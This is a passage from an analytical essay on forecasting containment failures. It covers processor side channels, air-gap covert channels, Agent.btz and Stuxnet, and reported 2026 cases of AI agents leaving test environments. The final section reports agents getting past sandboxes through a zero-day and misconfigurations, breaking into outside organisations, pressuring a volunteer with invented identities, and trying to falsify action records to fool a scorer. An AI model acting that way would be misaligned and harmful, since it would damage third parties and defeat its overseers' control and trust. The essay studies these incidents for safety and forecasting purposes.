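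The more specific parts of Schneier's forecast were less accurate. *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier, 2018) quotes in full his January prediction that the coming flaws would be worse than Spectre and Meltdown, that some would let attackers change or delete data, and that people would have to throw their devices away. The flaws in the table leak data, and software or processor updates have mitigated many of them, often with some loss of speed. The post also includes a rare count of failed attempts, reporting that the team that found seven new attacks had tried six others that did not work.

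### A forecast that somebody acted on

The developers of OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system whose old flaws Ozment and Schechter had counted, predicted more flaws and acted on the prediction. In June 2018 they turned off hyper-threading on Intel processors. The developer Mark Kettenis wrote that they "strongly suspect" hyper-threading would make several flaws like Spectre exploitable (quoted in bit-tech's *OpenBSD disables Hyper-Threading over security concerns*). In August the project's founder, Theo de Raadt, urged everyone to turn it off and said that it would make most future flaws worse. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel disagreed and said most users could leave it on if they installed the other fixes.

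In May 2019 researchers published RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad, which exploit hyper-threading. In a talk on these flaws, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that OpenBSD had been right to guess that there would be more problems in this area, and that its decision to disable hyper-threading had prevented almost all of the new ones automatically. The decision also reduced speed. In his example, building the Linux kernel took a 15 percent performance loss with hyper-threading off and 2 percent with it on.

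This is probably the best example on record of a useful forecast that didn't name the route. OpenBSD's developers could see that two programs on one core share too much without knowing which flaw would come next. But de Raadt said that an unpublished research paper had prompted the change, according to Ars Technica's *Hyperthreading under scrutiny with new TLBleed crypto key leak*. A message on an Openwall mailing list (2018) also pointed out that FreeBSD, a related operating system, had already recommended turning hyper-threading off in May 2005.

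Linux's developers now plan for processor flaws that nobody has found. The kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* describes settings that let an administrator choose which kinds of attack to defend against, such as attacks from a virtual machine on its host. When somebody finds a new flaw, the developers add its defence to the group for that kind of attack, so administrators probably won't have to change anything.

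### Counting what followed

The number of flaws that followed depends on who counts them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Hardware vulnerabilities* page had 18 entries in September 2026. Five describe defences or other settings, one covers Spectre itself, and one describes a flaw that can crash a computer but does not leak data. The other 11 describe kinds of leak that became public between August 2018 and September 2025, with at least one in every year except 2021.

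A forecaster could therefore have done well with a simple dated prediction. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance each January from 2019 to 2025 that Linux would list a new kind of leak that year would have been right six times out of seven, with an average Brier score of 0.12, about half the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

The Linux list is a conservative count, since one entry covers RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad. Intel is even more conservative and lists some recent side-channel studies as having introduced no new vulnerabilities.

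*Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) also counts security bulletins for Qubes, an operating system that keeps a user's activities apart in separate virtual machines. Of the 73 bulletins Qubes published from 2018 to August 2025, 23 concerned this class of processor leak or related processor updates, about three a year. None of the 36 earlier bulletins did. The total number of bulletins per year showed no clear trend after 2018, and averaging the previous three years' totals predicted the next year's to within about 2.7 bulletins on average. More elaborate models did no better. So people who said that more flaws would follow could soon have given a rate as well, with very little work.

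That rate may not last if the searchers change, as they did before the 2026 forecast of software flaws proved wrong. *DejaVuzz* (2025) describes an automated testing tool that found five previously unknown leaks of this class.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

Nearly all of these results are laboratory demonstrations of reading data under set conditions, not of a program taking control of its host. Some of the conditions are demanding. The attack in *SKYFALL*, for instance, requires software that already has high privileges on the machine. An attacker with those privileges has already escaped an ordinary sandbox, so the attack mainly threatens customers who want to keep secrets from the company that hosts them.

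A leak can still help a program get control later, for example by revealing a password. But that takes at least one more step, which a forecaster leaves out by counting every new side channel as an escape.

There is little evidence that these flaws have been used in real attacks. When Variant 4 became public in May 2018, Intel said it had no reports of anyone using it, according to HotHardware's *Intel And Microsoft Disclose Latest Spectre-Style CPU Flaw*. A year later, Apple said it knew of no exploits of RIDL or related flaws affecting customers, in a statement Tsai quotes in *Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) Mitigation*. No later case of such use has become as well known as the 2025 attacks on ESXi.

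The lack of reports is weak evidence, however. Kroah-Hartman warned in October 2019 that nobody can tell whether someone is exploiting these flaws (De Maesschalck 2019, *Linux kernel maintainer recommends to disable Intel Hyper-Threading for security reasons*). Lampson had made the same point in 1973, when he wrote that a customer has evidence when a program gives wrong answers, but that a leak generally leaves none. If attackers had used such a flaw against 20 companies, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of noticing, the chance that nobody noticed would be about 67 percent. Like virtual machine escapes, these leaks may well be both rare in practice and hard to detect.

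### Whether Lampson named a route

Both sides of the argument about containment can cite Lampson. Critics can say he explained why leaks would happen: information can pass between two programs if they share something that one can affect and the other can observe. Forecasters can reply that he named no part of any processor, admitted that nobody was likely to find every channel, and was still right about a kind of signal that researchers were using 45 years later.

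Lampson is best described as having stated a mechanism in general terms, which is less than naming a route but more than offering none. A processor designer in 1995 could not have used his note to find Spectre, but the note did provide much of what critics want from a causal story. Designers could learn from it what to change, since programs that share less can leak less. They could also use it to compare barriers. A program on a busy shared server should leak more easily than one alone on its own machine, and a switched-off computer in a cupboard should not leak at all. Stolen passwords and ordinary programming errors fall outside the class, so Lampson gets no credit for predicting those.

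Lampson deserves only partial credit for predicting Spectre. In his problem, the confined program deliberately sends data to a partner outside, whereas Spectre lets a program read data that another program never tried to send. He anticipated the kind of signal, but not that processors would reveal so much of their memory through it. He also gave no dates. Kocher's attacks came 23 years after his 1973 note, and Spectre came 45 years after it.

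If a confined AI system shares hardware with something outside that can receive its signals, a forecaster can use Lampson's reasoning to predict that the system will leak information. Without a partner outside, the system may gain little from a covert channel, although it might still read its neighbours' secrets. Removing the network connection does not rule out leaks, because researchers have also sent signals across air gaps. But Lampson's reasoning gives almost no support to a forecast that the system will take control of its host, just as timing channels threaten only seL4's guarantee against leaks. Predicting a takeover requires a different general mechanism, such as the amount of unverified code that the system can reach.

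## Air gaps, Stuxnet and what crossed in practice

Disconnecting a computer from every network removes most of its channels to the outside, but the computer still gives off sound, light, heat and radio waves. Researchers have used all of these in laboratories to get data across an air gap. In publicly known attacks, however, spies and saboteurs mostly relied on a USB drive that somebody carried across.

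### Signals in the laboratory

Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has done much of the laboratory work on these covert channels. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes more than 30 of them. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares 16, which use radio, light, sound, vibration, heat, magnetism or electric current.

The survey gives the time each channel needs to send 256 bits, the length of a typical encryption key. The fastest takes less than a second, and the slowest, which uses heat, takes between 32 and 256 hours. Three of the 16 channels never reach 1 bit per second. The American criteria of 1985 accepted channels slower than that in most settings. The channels work over distances from a few centimetres to a little over 30 metres.

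*LaserShark* (2021) reports a much faster channel that carried 100,000 bits per second over 25 metres. At that speed the key would take about three thousandths of a second, but one terabyte, which is about as much space as the weights of a large AI model can take up, would still take two and a half years. A program could therefore leak a password this way fairly easily, but a large model would have great trouble sending out a copy of itself.

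These figures come from favourable conditions. Park and colleagues assume that malicious software is already running on the isolated computer, that a receiver is within range, and that nothing interferes with the signal. They add that real transmissions are often much slower because the sender has to avoid being noticed. *LaserShark* calls the practical usefulness of earlier channels "questionable", though it presents its own as a real threat.

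New channels keep appearing. *SmartAttack* (2025) added one in June, and *SPECTER* (2026) added another in October, though the computer's user may see signs of the latter. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) sent radio commands in the opposite direction, into an isolated device, but that device also had to be running the attacker's code already.

Getting the code onto the computer is a large part of a spy's job. A confined AI system is already on the computer, so in this respect the laboratory work fits the AI prediction better than it fits espionage. However, a spy who plants the software can also arrange for somebody to receive the signal, whereas an AI system needs a cooperative person or device outside, as the program in Lampson's note did.

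### Seventeen sets of tools

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware built to communicate across air gaps. It counted 17 frameworks, or sets of programs that work together, from a 15-year period. Four of them became known in the first half of 2020.

All 17 frameworks attacked Windows computers to spy on their targets, and all used USB drives to carry data across the gap. About half could only bring information out, so the attackers could not send new instructions in. Some frameworks depended on an employee unknowingly carrying an infected drive between a connected computer and an isolated one. Others apparently needed an accomplice on site.

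ESET found no case in which attackers had used sound, light or any similar signal. Some people had claimed sightings, but nobody had published one that other experts could check. Like the processor leaks, these channels are well established in the laboratory but almost never appear in records of real attacks.

All 17 frameworks used USB drives. If they were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 16 percent of all such malware used anything else. But investigators can find a malicious file on a drive long after the attack, while a sound or a flicker of light is gone. If they are ten times as likely to discover a framework that uses USB drives as one that does not, the same calculation allows for as many as two thirds of all frameworks to use other methods.

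The real share is probably far lower, because an attacker who got in on a USB drive can usually get the data out on one too, and so has little reason to build anything cleverer. Criminals with a stolen password likewise don't bother with a virtual machine escape. The record is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would do if an organisation really did keep every drive out.

Later attacks also used USB drives. Guri's survey includes WispRider, which became public in 2023. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (October 2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, from at least August 2019, and on a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. *Talking to the Airgap*, written at the end of 2025, still gives Stuxnet as its example of a crossing by portable media.

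Someone who read ESET's review in 2021 could have correctly predicted that another framework would become public by the end of 2024 and that it would use USB drives. The first part was easy to predict, since at a rate of 17 frameworks in 15 years, the chance of three years without a new one is only about 3 percent.

Counts for recent years are probably too low, because these tools take so long to find. SecurityWeek notes that the oldest known sample, from a tool called USBStealer, dates from 2005, but that nobody described the tool publicly until 2014. The embassy in Belarus had been under attack for about five years before ESET's announcement.

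### A worm on military networks

One of the 17 is Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that infected American military networks in 2008, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed two years later in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) that the infection began when somebody put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) describes the infection as the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

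The Pentagon had not expected this. "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Lynn said, as quoted by CHDS, an American centre that trains homeland security officials. Yet only a year earlier, Shirey's glossary had included the route in its definition of an air gap, which described a person carrying a disk from one computer to the other.

It is less clear that a state was behind the worm. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and some experts have attributed Agent.btz to the well-known spying group Turla, though ESET notes that others are unconvinced. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the worm was a variant of a relatively harmless one already three years old, and that some of the troops who helped contain it found Lynn's claim hard to support. Lynn did not think the worm was sophisticated. "It isn't the most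 capable threat, but that's the point," he said, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010).

If the sceptics are right, a mediocre program got into classified networks more or less by accident, because soldiers used the same drives on both sides of the air gap. That would be good evidence that air gaps fail through ordinary habits, but no evidence that more capable programs defeat them more often.

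### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was designed to sabotage the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes it to several years of planning, mainly by the United States and Israel, and warns that the public record rests on "opaque and selectively available sources".

The security company Symantec later found an early version of Stuxnet that was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. The better-known versions infected their first computers in June and July 2009, with further waves between March and May 2010. The company VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010, about a year after the first 2009 infections.

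Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traces about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm must have reached them another way, most likely on a removable drive. According to an analysis Schneier quotes in *More on Stuxnet*, it was carried in by contractors who were authorised to enter the plant and had weaker security than the plant did.

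Stuxnet's use of four zero-days was unprecedented, and accounts usually stress it, but the number is a poor guide to what it took to cross this particular air gap. The attackers were not the only people who knew about two of the flaws. According to Symantec's timeline, a security magazine published details of one in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft fixed it, and another piece of malware was already using a second in November 2008. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet did not use that second flaw. If Stuxnet broke centrifuges at the end of 2009, as many people believe, it did so without all four zero-days.

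Symantec guesses that five to ten core developers spent about six months on Stuxnet, while others tested it and managed the project. The team would have needed plans of the target's equipment and a replica to practise on.

### How many centrifuges

The usual figure for the damage, 1,000 centrifuges, is an estimate, since nobody had counted broken machines. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used international inspectors' reports of which groups of centrifuges were running, and concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010.

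| Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---:|---|
| Inspectors' report, February 2010 | 1,804 | Centrifuges disconnected in one section |
| Albright and colleagues | about 1,000 | Centrifuges replaced, so presumably broken |
| Iran's president, November 2010 | "a limited number" | Centrifuges with problems |
| Head of Iran's atomic agency, November 2010 | none | Equipment harmed |
| RTÉ | about 1,000 of 5,000 | Centrifuges destroyed |

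Centrifuges may be disconnected without being broken, and they may break for reasons other than Stuxnet. These machines failed at a rate of up to 10 percent a year. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, so it could have lost about 220 in any three months without sabotage. Albright and colleagues also considered bad manufacturing as an explanation, and could not confirm that the plant had the type of equipment Stuxnet targeted.

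Iran had reasons to play the damage down, and its two statements conflict. Outside Iran, people have tended to state the number with more certainty as they repeat it. Aanonsen cites the 2010 estimate for the destruction of "over a thousand" centrifuges. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gives 1,000 out of 5,000, or a fifth, but the loss was closer to a ninth of the centrifuges installed. The 5,000 may include only the ones that were running.

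In a later report quoted by Iran Times, the institute that produced the original estimate said the "relatively limited damage" suggests that destroying centrifuges this way is harder than people think. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013.

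For a forecast about containment, Stuxnet's crossing of the air gap matters more than the damage it did, and there is better evidence for the crossing. Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused trouble with centrifuges, and the head of its atomic agency said a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites. Someone who predicted that an attacker would get software into the plant would probably have been right, but would have been wrong to predict that the software would cripple it.

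### Beyond the target

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. About 60 percent were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 other countries. Symantec thinks the worm left the first five organisations through their dealings with partners, and regards the wider spread as an unintended side effect. The developers had included some code to limit the spread, but it evidently was not enough.

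This part of the story most resembles what the AI forecaster predicts, since a program ended up in places where its makers had no use for it. But they had built it to copy itself, and it got out through ordinary business contacts, without overcoming a barrier designed to keep it in. The count also doesn't measure spread across air gaps, because it includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers over the internet.

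### Who had said so

Reuters' *Wary of naked force, Israel eyes cyberwar on Iran*, published in July 2009, reports Scott Borg's speculation about how Israel might attack Iran. Borg directed a research group that advised the American government on computer security. He described malicious software that would damage the controls of sites such as uranium enrichment plants. He expected the sites to be cut off from outside computers, so agents would have to hide the software in programs the Iranians used or get technicians to carry it in without knowing. He said "a contaminated USB stick would be enough."

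Borg got the kind of target, the suspected attacker and the route right, almost a year before the public heard of Stuxnet. This is close to what critics of the AI prediction ask for. A plant manager who took the article seriously could have restricted USB sticks and checked contractors' laptops more carefully. Borg also said that the effects of such an attack would be hard to judge, because the victim can hide the damage. People were still arguing about how much damage the centrifuges had suffered years later.

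Borg's remark has weaknesses as a forecast. He was answering a question about what Israel might do, and he gave no probability or deadline. The remark was also not as early as it seems, because Stuxnet had already infected computers at three organisations in Iran when Stabroek News carried the story, *Wary of naked force, Israelis eye cyberwar on Iran* (2009), on 9 July. The route was not new either, since Agent.btz had reached classified American networks on a flash drive the year before.

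A forecaster who couldn't name the route could have done about as well on the main point. People carry things into and out of every working plant, and a government that badly wants to get something in will probably find someone to carry it. This is a general mechanism, like Lampson's, and it would have supported a forecast that an attack would reach some isolated plant, but not that the plant would be Natanz or the year 2009.

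### The vivid routes and the ordinary one

No publicly disclosed attack has used heat or radio to get data out of an isolated computer, according to ESET. It complains that these theoretical techniques "have received a lot of attention" and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. A well-read person asked in 2015 how data might leave such a computer might well have answered heat or radio, because those methods had been in the news, and that answer would have been wrong for every publicly known attack.

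This result is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. A forecaster who supports the prediction with a list of ingenious signals is relying on the routes with the weakest record. But a critic who shows that each of those signals is slow, short-ranged and easy to block has not shown that the air gap will hold, because the usual failure involved none of them. The best forecast would have been that somebody would carry something across, with the details left open.

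But the same record is little evidence that a program can cross an air gap by its own ability, because any skill these crossings show belongs mostly to people outside the gap. ESET attributes all 17 frameworks to organised groups of the kind that work for or alongside governments, and says it can do so "without fear of contradiction". That claim is a little too confident if the doubters are right about Agent.btz. The groups chose the targets, studied them, wrote the software and waited for the results. Where no employee would carry the drive unknowingly, they apparently had a person on the ground.

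Stuxnet is a partial exception. The computers it targeted probably had no internet access, so its developers had to put everything it needed into the program beforehand. Once inside, it had to find its target and act without instructions. That shows how much a program can do alone after it has crossed, but the developers had made the difficult decisions months earlier, using plans of the equipment. A capable AI system might be able to make such decisions itself, although no crossing in this record tests whether it could.

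A confined AI system would also start inside the air gap, whereas the spies started outside it. It would need to get something out, and it could not send an agent to a contractor's office, but it would have regular contact with the people who use it. They would run it for its answers, and if the computer is isolated, someone has to carry those answers out on paper or on a drive. Operators can limit what goes out, for example to short pieces of text that a person reads first. This would make the air gap much stronger than the one at Natanz, though how well it works would depend on whether operators keep doing it when they are busy.

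### The air gaps that held

Seventeen is the number of frameworks, not the number of successful crossings, since one framework may have crossed many gaps and another none. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents, which describe them as in use between 2013 and 2016. ESET never found copies of these three to examine.

To calculate a failure rate from any of this, we would need to know how many isolated networks there were and how many of them somebody tried to enter. Nobody has published either number. If there had been 1,000 such networks throughout the 15 years, and each framework had crossed exactly one gap, the rate would be about 0.11 percent per network per year. With 100,000 networks, it would be a hundred times lower. Both totals are invented, and there is no public evidence of which is closer to the real one.

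The usual way of collecting such data does not work either. Security companies learn about most attacks from reports their products send back from customers' computers, but a computer on an isolated network cannot send them. ESET calls this "a significant blind spot". The blind spot hides failed attacks as well as successful ones, so we can't say in which direction the known cases are biased.

South Korea offers a little evidence that separating networks can help. Its government began separating public bodies' internal networks from the internet in 2008 and later extended the requirement to banks and insurers. Park and colleagues cite reports by the government and financial authorities that security incidents fell significantly afterwards, though they also mention that hackers got into the defence ministry in 2016. The fall may have had other causes, and not all of the separation was physical,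 so some of these networks were not strictly air-gapped. Still, it suggests that separation stops many attacks, although most of the attackers were presumably much less patient than the makers of Stuxnet.

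## AI agents that left their test environments

People carried Agent.btz and Stuxnet across air gaps. In 2026 AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents under test had reached outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. In several of these cases the agent had no working barrier to defeat, although news stories called most of the cases escapes.

| Case, with the date it became public | Did anyone tell it to get out? | The barrier | Result |
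|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | In place, and the model got past it | It emailed a researcher |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | No | In place, and the model got past it | It published a result on GitHub |
| OpenAI's models in a hacking test, July 2026 | No | In place except for one restricted link, and the models got past it | They broke into Hugging Face |
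| Claude models, from July 2026 | No | Missing by mistake | They entered outside organisations' systems |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, August 2026 | No | Missing by mistake | It entered another company's system |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, August 2026 | No | Incomplete | It looked up answers |
| Agents tested by AISI, August 2026 | No | Internet access allowed on purpose | They took 19 unsanctioned actions |

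### Barriers that agents got past

Anthropic's researchers put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox with restricted network access. They told it to get past the restrictions and contact one of them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page. It succeeded, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of what it had done on several obscure websites without being asked, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

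Like a high benchmark score, this shows ability but not motive. The sandbox was also separate from the computers that held the model's weights. The model did not reach those weights or Anthropic's internal systems, so it could not have copied itself out.

Mythos Preview also had little trouble escaping containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the paper behind AISI's benchmark, appeared in March 2026. The researchers later revised it because Mythos Preview had saturated the benchmark, scoring too high for it to measure further improvement.

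On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to leave. The environment had no direct internet connection, but it was linked to an internal service that was online and fetched software packages. The models got out by using a zero-day vulnerability in that service.

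OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) reports that an agent first reached the internet on 26 May, during training. In early July, heavy use by agents brought the package service down. Staff blocked one known flaw, removed some exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service. The rebuilt service dates from 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

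Forecasters can cite this case to support their reply that closing one route changes little. But it is not a clean test, because the people leading the repair did not understand what the agents had been doing, even though a team at OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet in late May.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case, involving a model that could work on one task for very long periods. Its users told it to post a result only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the task's public instructions said to post on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published the result. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

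That comparison supports the claim that more capable systems get past barriers that stopped weaker ones. But OpenAI attributes the difference largely to persistence, and a barrier that fails after an hour was probably weak.

### Barriers that were missing

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

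A much simpler agent had left through a similar opening years earlier. *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (Axios, 2026) reports that in 2019 the founders of Horizon3.ai, a security company, ran a prototype agent on one founder's home network. A misconfigured firewall let it out, and it began scanning other systems. The Claude cases are therefore evidence about what capable agents do once they are online, but they provide very little evidence that agents get online because they are capable.

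Meta's case has the same cause. Osmonbekov (2026) reported it in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, under a headline about agents that had "gone rogue". US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model had carried out "an autonomous attack", though she also mentioned a misconfiguration. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet", and confirmed that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's system. The News reported that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sandbox escape.

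The news stories described the attack accurately but were misleading about the barrier. Meta was the third large AI company to report such a case, but its case was not a third independent failure, because someone at Irregular made a single mistake that affected two customers.

The Moonshot case is harder to classify. Moonshot, a Chinese company, appears to have published no account, so the evidence comes from Frontier Security, an American research company that tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3. Insurance Journal (2026) explains that Frontier ran the test independently, using software that AISI gives away, although Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* described the sandbox as AISI's. The model did not attack any other company.

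Forkast reports that Frontier's chief executive said "We found a leak in the sandbox," and that the configuration is disputed. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* states that the sandbox was improperly configured, blocking some web traffic but not the tools the model used. Because the barrier was incomplete, the case is weak evidence about properly configured sandboxes.

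### Agents that were allowed online

AISI gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

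Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. If no run involved both models, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or 3 percent. AISI had switched off the companies' filters against hacking for these tests.

AISI states that this was not an escape, and it found no agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine. But those 122 runs should not be counted as a success for the virtual machine, because the agents could already reach the internet and had little reason to break out.

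### Tasks that agents could not finish

The chess argument applies only to a system whose goal requires getting out. These cases suggest when an agent with an ordinary task acquires such a goal. The test that OpenAI's models were taking had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack on Hugging Face.

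Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had these tasks, and that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. AISI's exercise had a similar fault, since some prompts misled the agent into thinking it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI adds that in other runs agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

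An impossible task also keeps an agent working longer, and OpenAI reports that the agents behind the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning. The figures can't separate the effect of a blocked goal from that of extra time. Either way, a forecaster can now predict that agents with long runs and unsolvable tasks will test their barriers far more often than agents that can finish, which is more useful than predicting only that an agent will get out.

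### Why none of the counts is an escape rate

Anthropic's first review found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. (The figure of one in 47,000 near the beginning counts incidents, and the four runs that attacked the same organisation count as one.) In August Anthropic found a seventh run, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic reports that this search found the same seven runs and nothing else as serious.

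| Runs with unauthorised actions | Out of | Rate | What the larger number counts |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | Runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online |
| 7 | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million | Transcripts that an automatic scan flagged for closer review |
| 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million | Everything in the wider search |
| 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 | AISI's runs, all with internet access |

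The first and third rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, though they describe almost the same events. Adding millions of sealed or harmless runs lowers the rate without making any model safer. In the Claude cases, the useful denominator is the number of runs in which the connection was open, which Anthropic's first report does not give. Six is 1 percent of those runs if 600 of the 141,006 had an open connection, and 10 percent if 60 did.

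AISI's rate of one in 12 has a suitable denominator, because every run had internet access. But it comes from one unusually hard exercise with some faulty prompts, so it should not be applied to agents in general. It also measures how often agents misuse internet access they already have, not how often they get past a barrier.

Estimating an escape rate requires runs in which the barrier was sealed and the agent tried to get through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a search of the company's recent internal tests found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling, though some had used misconfigurations. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody can calculate a 3/n bound on the escape rate without the number of serious attempts. Even a million runs would reveal almost nothing about the sandbox if no agent tried to escape.

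Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the total was 30,000, then 4 percent exchanged messages and a little over 2 percent joined. These percentages don't give the chance that a single agent would get out alone, because the agents shared what they found, so hundreds could use one agent's discovery. Someone assessing a large batch of agents should therefore ask how likely it is that any of them finds a way out, and then how far the discovery can spread.

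The failure counts may also be too low. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before its first report had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. Its wider search makes many similar cases at Anthropic unlikely, but other companies may not have searched as thoroughly.

### What the models believed

Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told that there was no internet access, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real, and was cautiously optimistic about this.

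In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It adds that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the record and changed what it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise it as real. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it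 was allowed to attack it. It did this much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

This weakens the most reassuring explanation of the cases, that a well-meaning model simply made a mistake. It also does not support the view that the models were trying to get free. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Many of the OpenAI agents, however, looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, the purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, never people.

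### Forecasts made before July 2026

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an August commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), cites exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants worked through an imaginary loss of control at a leading AI company, and a February 2026 report on the warning signs. In spring 2026, IST argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the new model made AI systems harder to control.

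When AISI introduced its container benchmark in March 2026, it wrote that leading models could reliably exploit common misconfigurations, and that this ability would probably improve and extend to harder flaws. This was more specific than the Metaculus forecasts cited earlier, which included dates and probabilities but no route.

| Forecast | When | Route | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
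| Metaculus, unauthorised access before 2025 | December 2024 | None | End of 2024 | 5% |
| Metaculus, the same before 2033 | June 2025 | None | End of 2032 | 95% |
| Metaculus, when it would happen | July 2025 | None | Median July 2028 | 50% for January 2027 to May 2030 |
| IST's exercises and report | 2025 and February 2026 | None | None | None |
| AISI's benchmark | March 2026 | Kinds of flaw | None | None |

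AISI's warning does best on the test of describing a narrow class beforehand. Within four months of the warning, OpenAI's models went beyond common misconfigurations and used a previously unknown flaw. But "likely to improve" was an easy prediction to make about AI in 2026. AISI was also describing what models could do if told to, so its warning gets less credit for the cases in which they acted without being told to.

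The Metaculus forecasts are the only ones in the table that can be scored. Their forecast of timing looks less accurate than it did in July. If the question's rules count the Claude case of January 2026, the event came a full year before the earliest date in the forecasters' middle range. No forecast in the table combined a kind of route with a date and a probability.

IST's "knew" is too strong for the evidence it cites. An exercise about a loss of control assumes that control has been lost, so it can't show how likely that is. According to IST, the exercises did show that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do, and the incidents support this finding. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access at OpenAI and the alert on 19 July that led its staff to the Hugging Face attack. AISI's alert came sooner, three days after the behaviour began,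 and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

Some practitioners say that none of this was surprising. Snehal Antani, the chief executive of Horizon3.ai, told Axios that the AI companies' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among people who know the field. The company's experience in 2019 is a precedent that gave anyone who had heard of it a reason to expect more such cases. But Antani was speaking in August 2026, so his remark doesn't count as a forecast.

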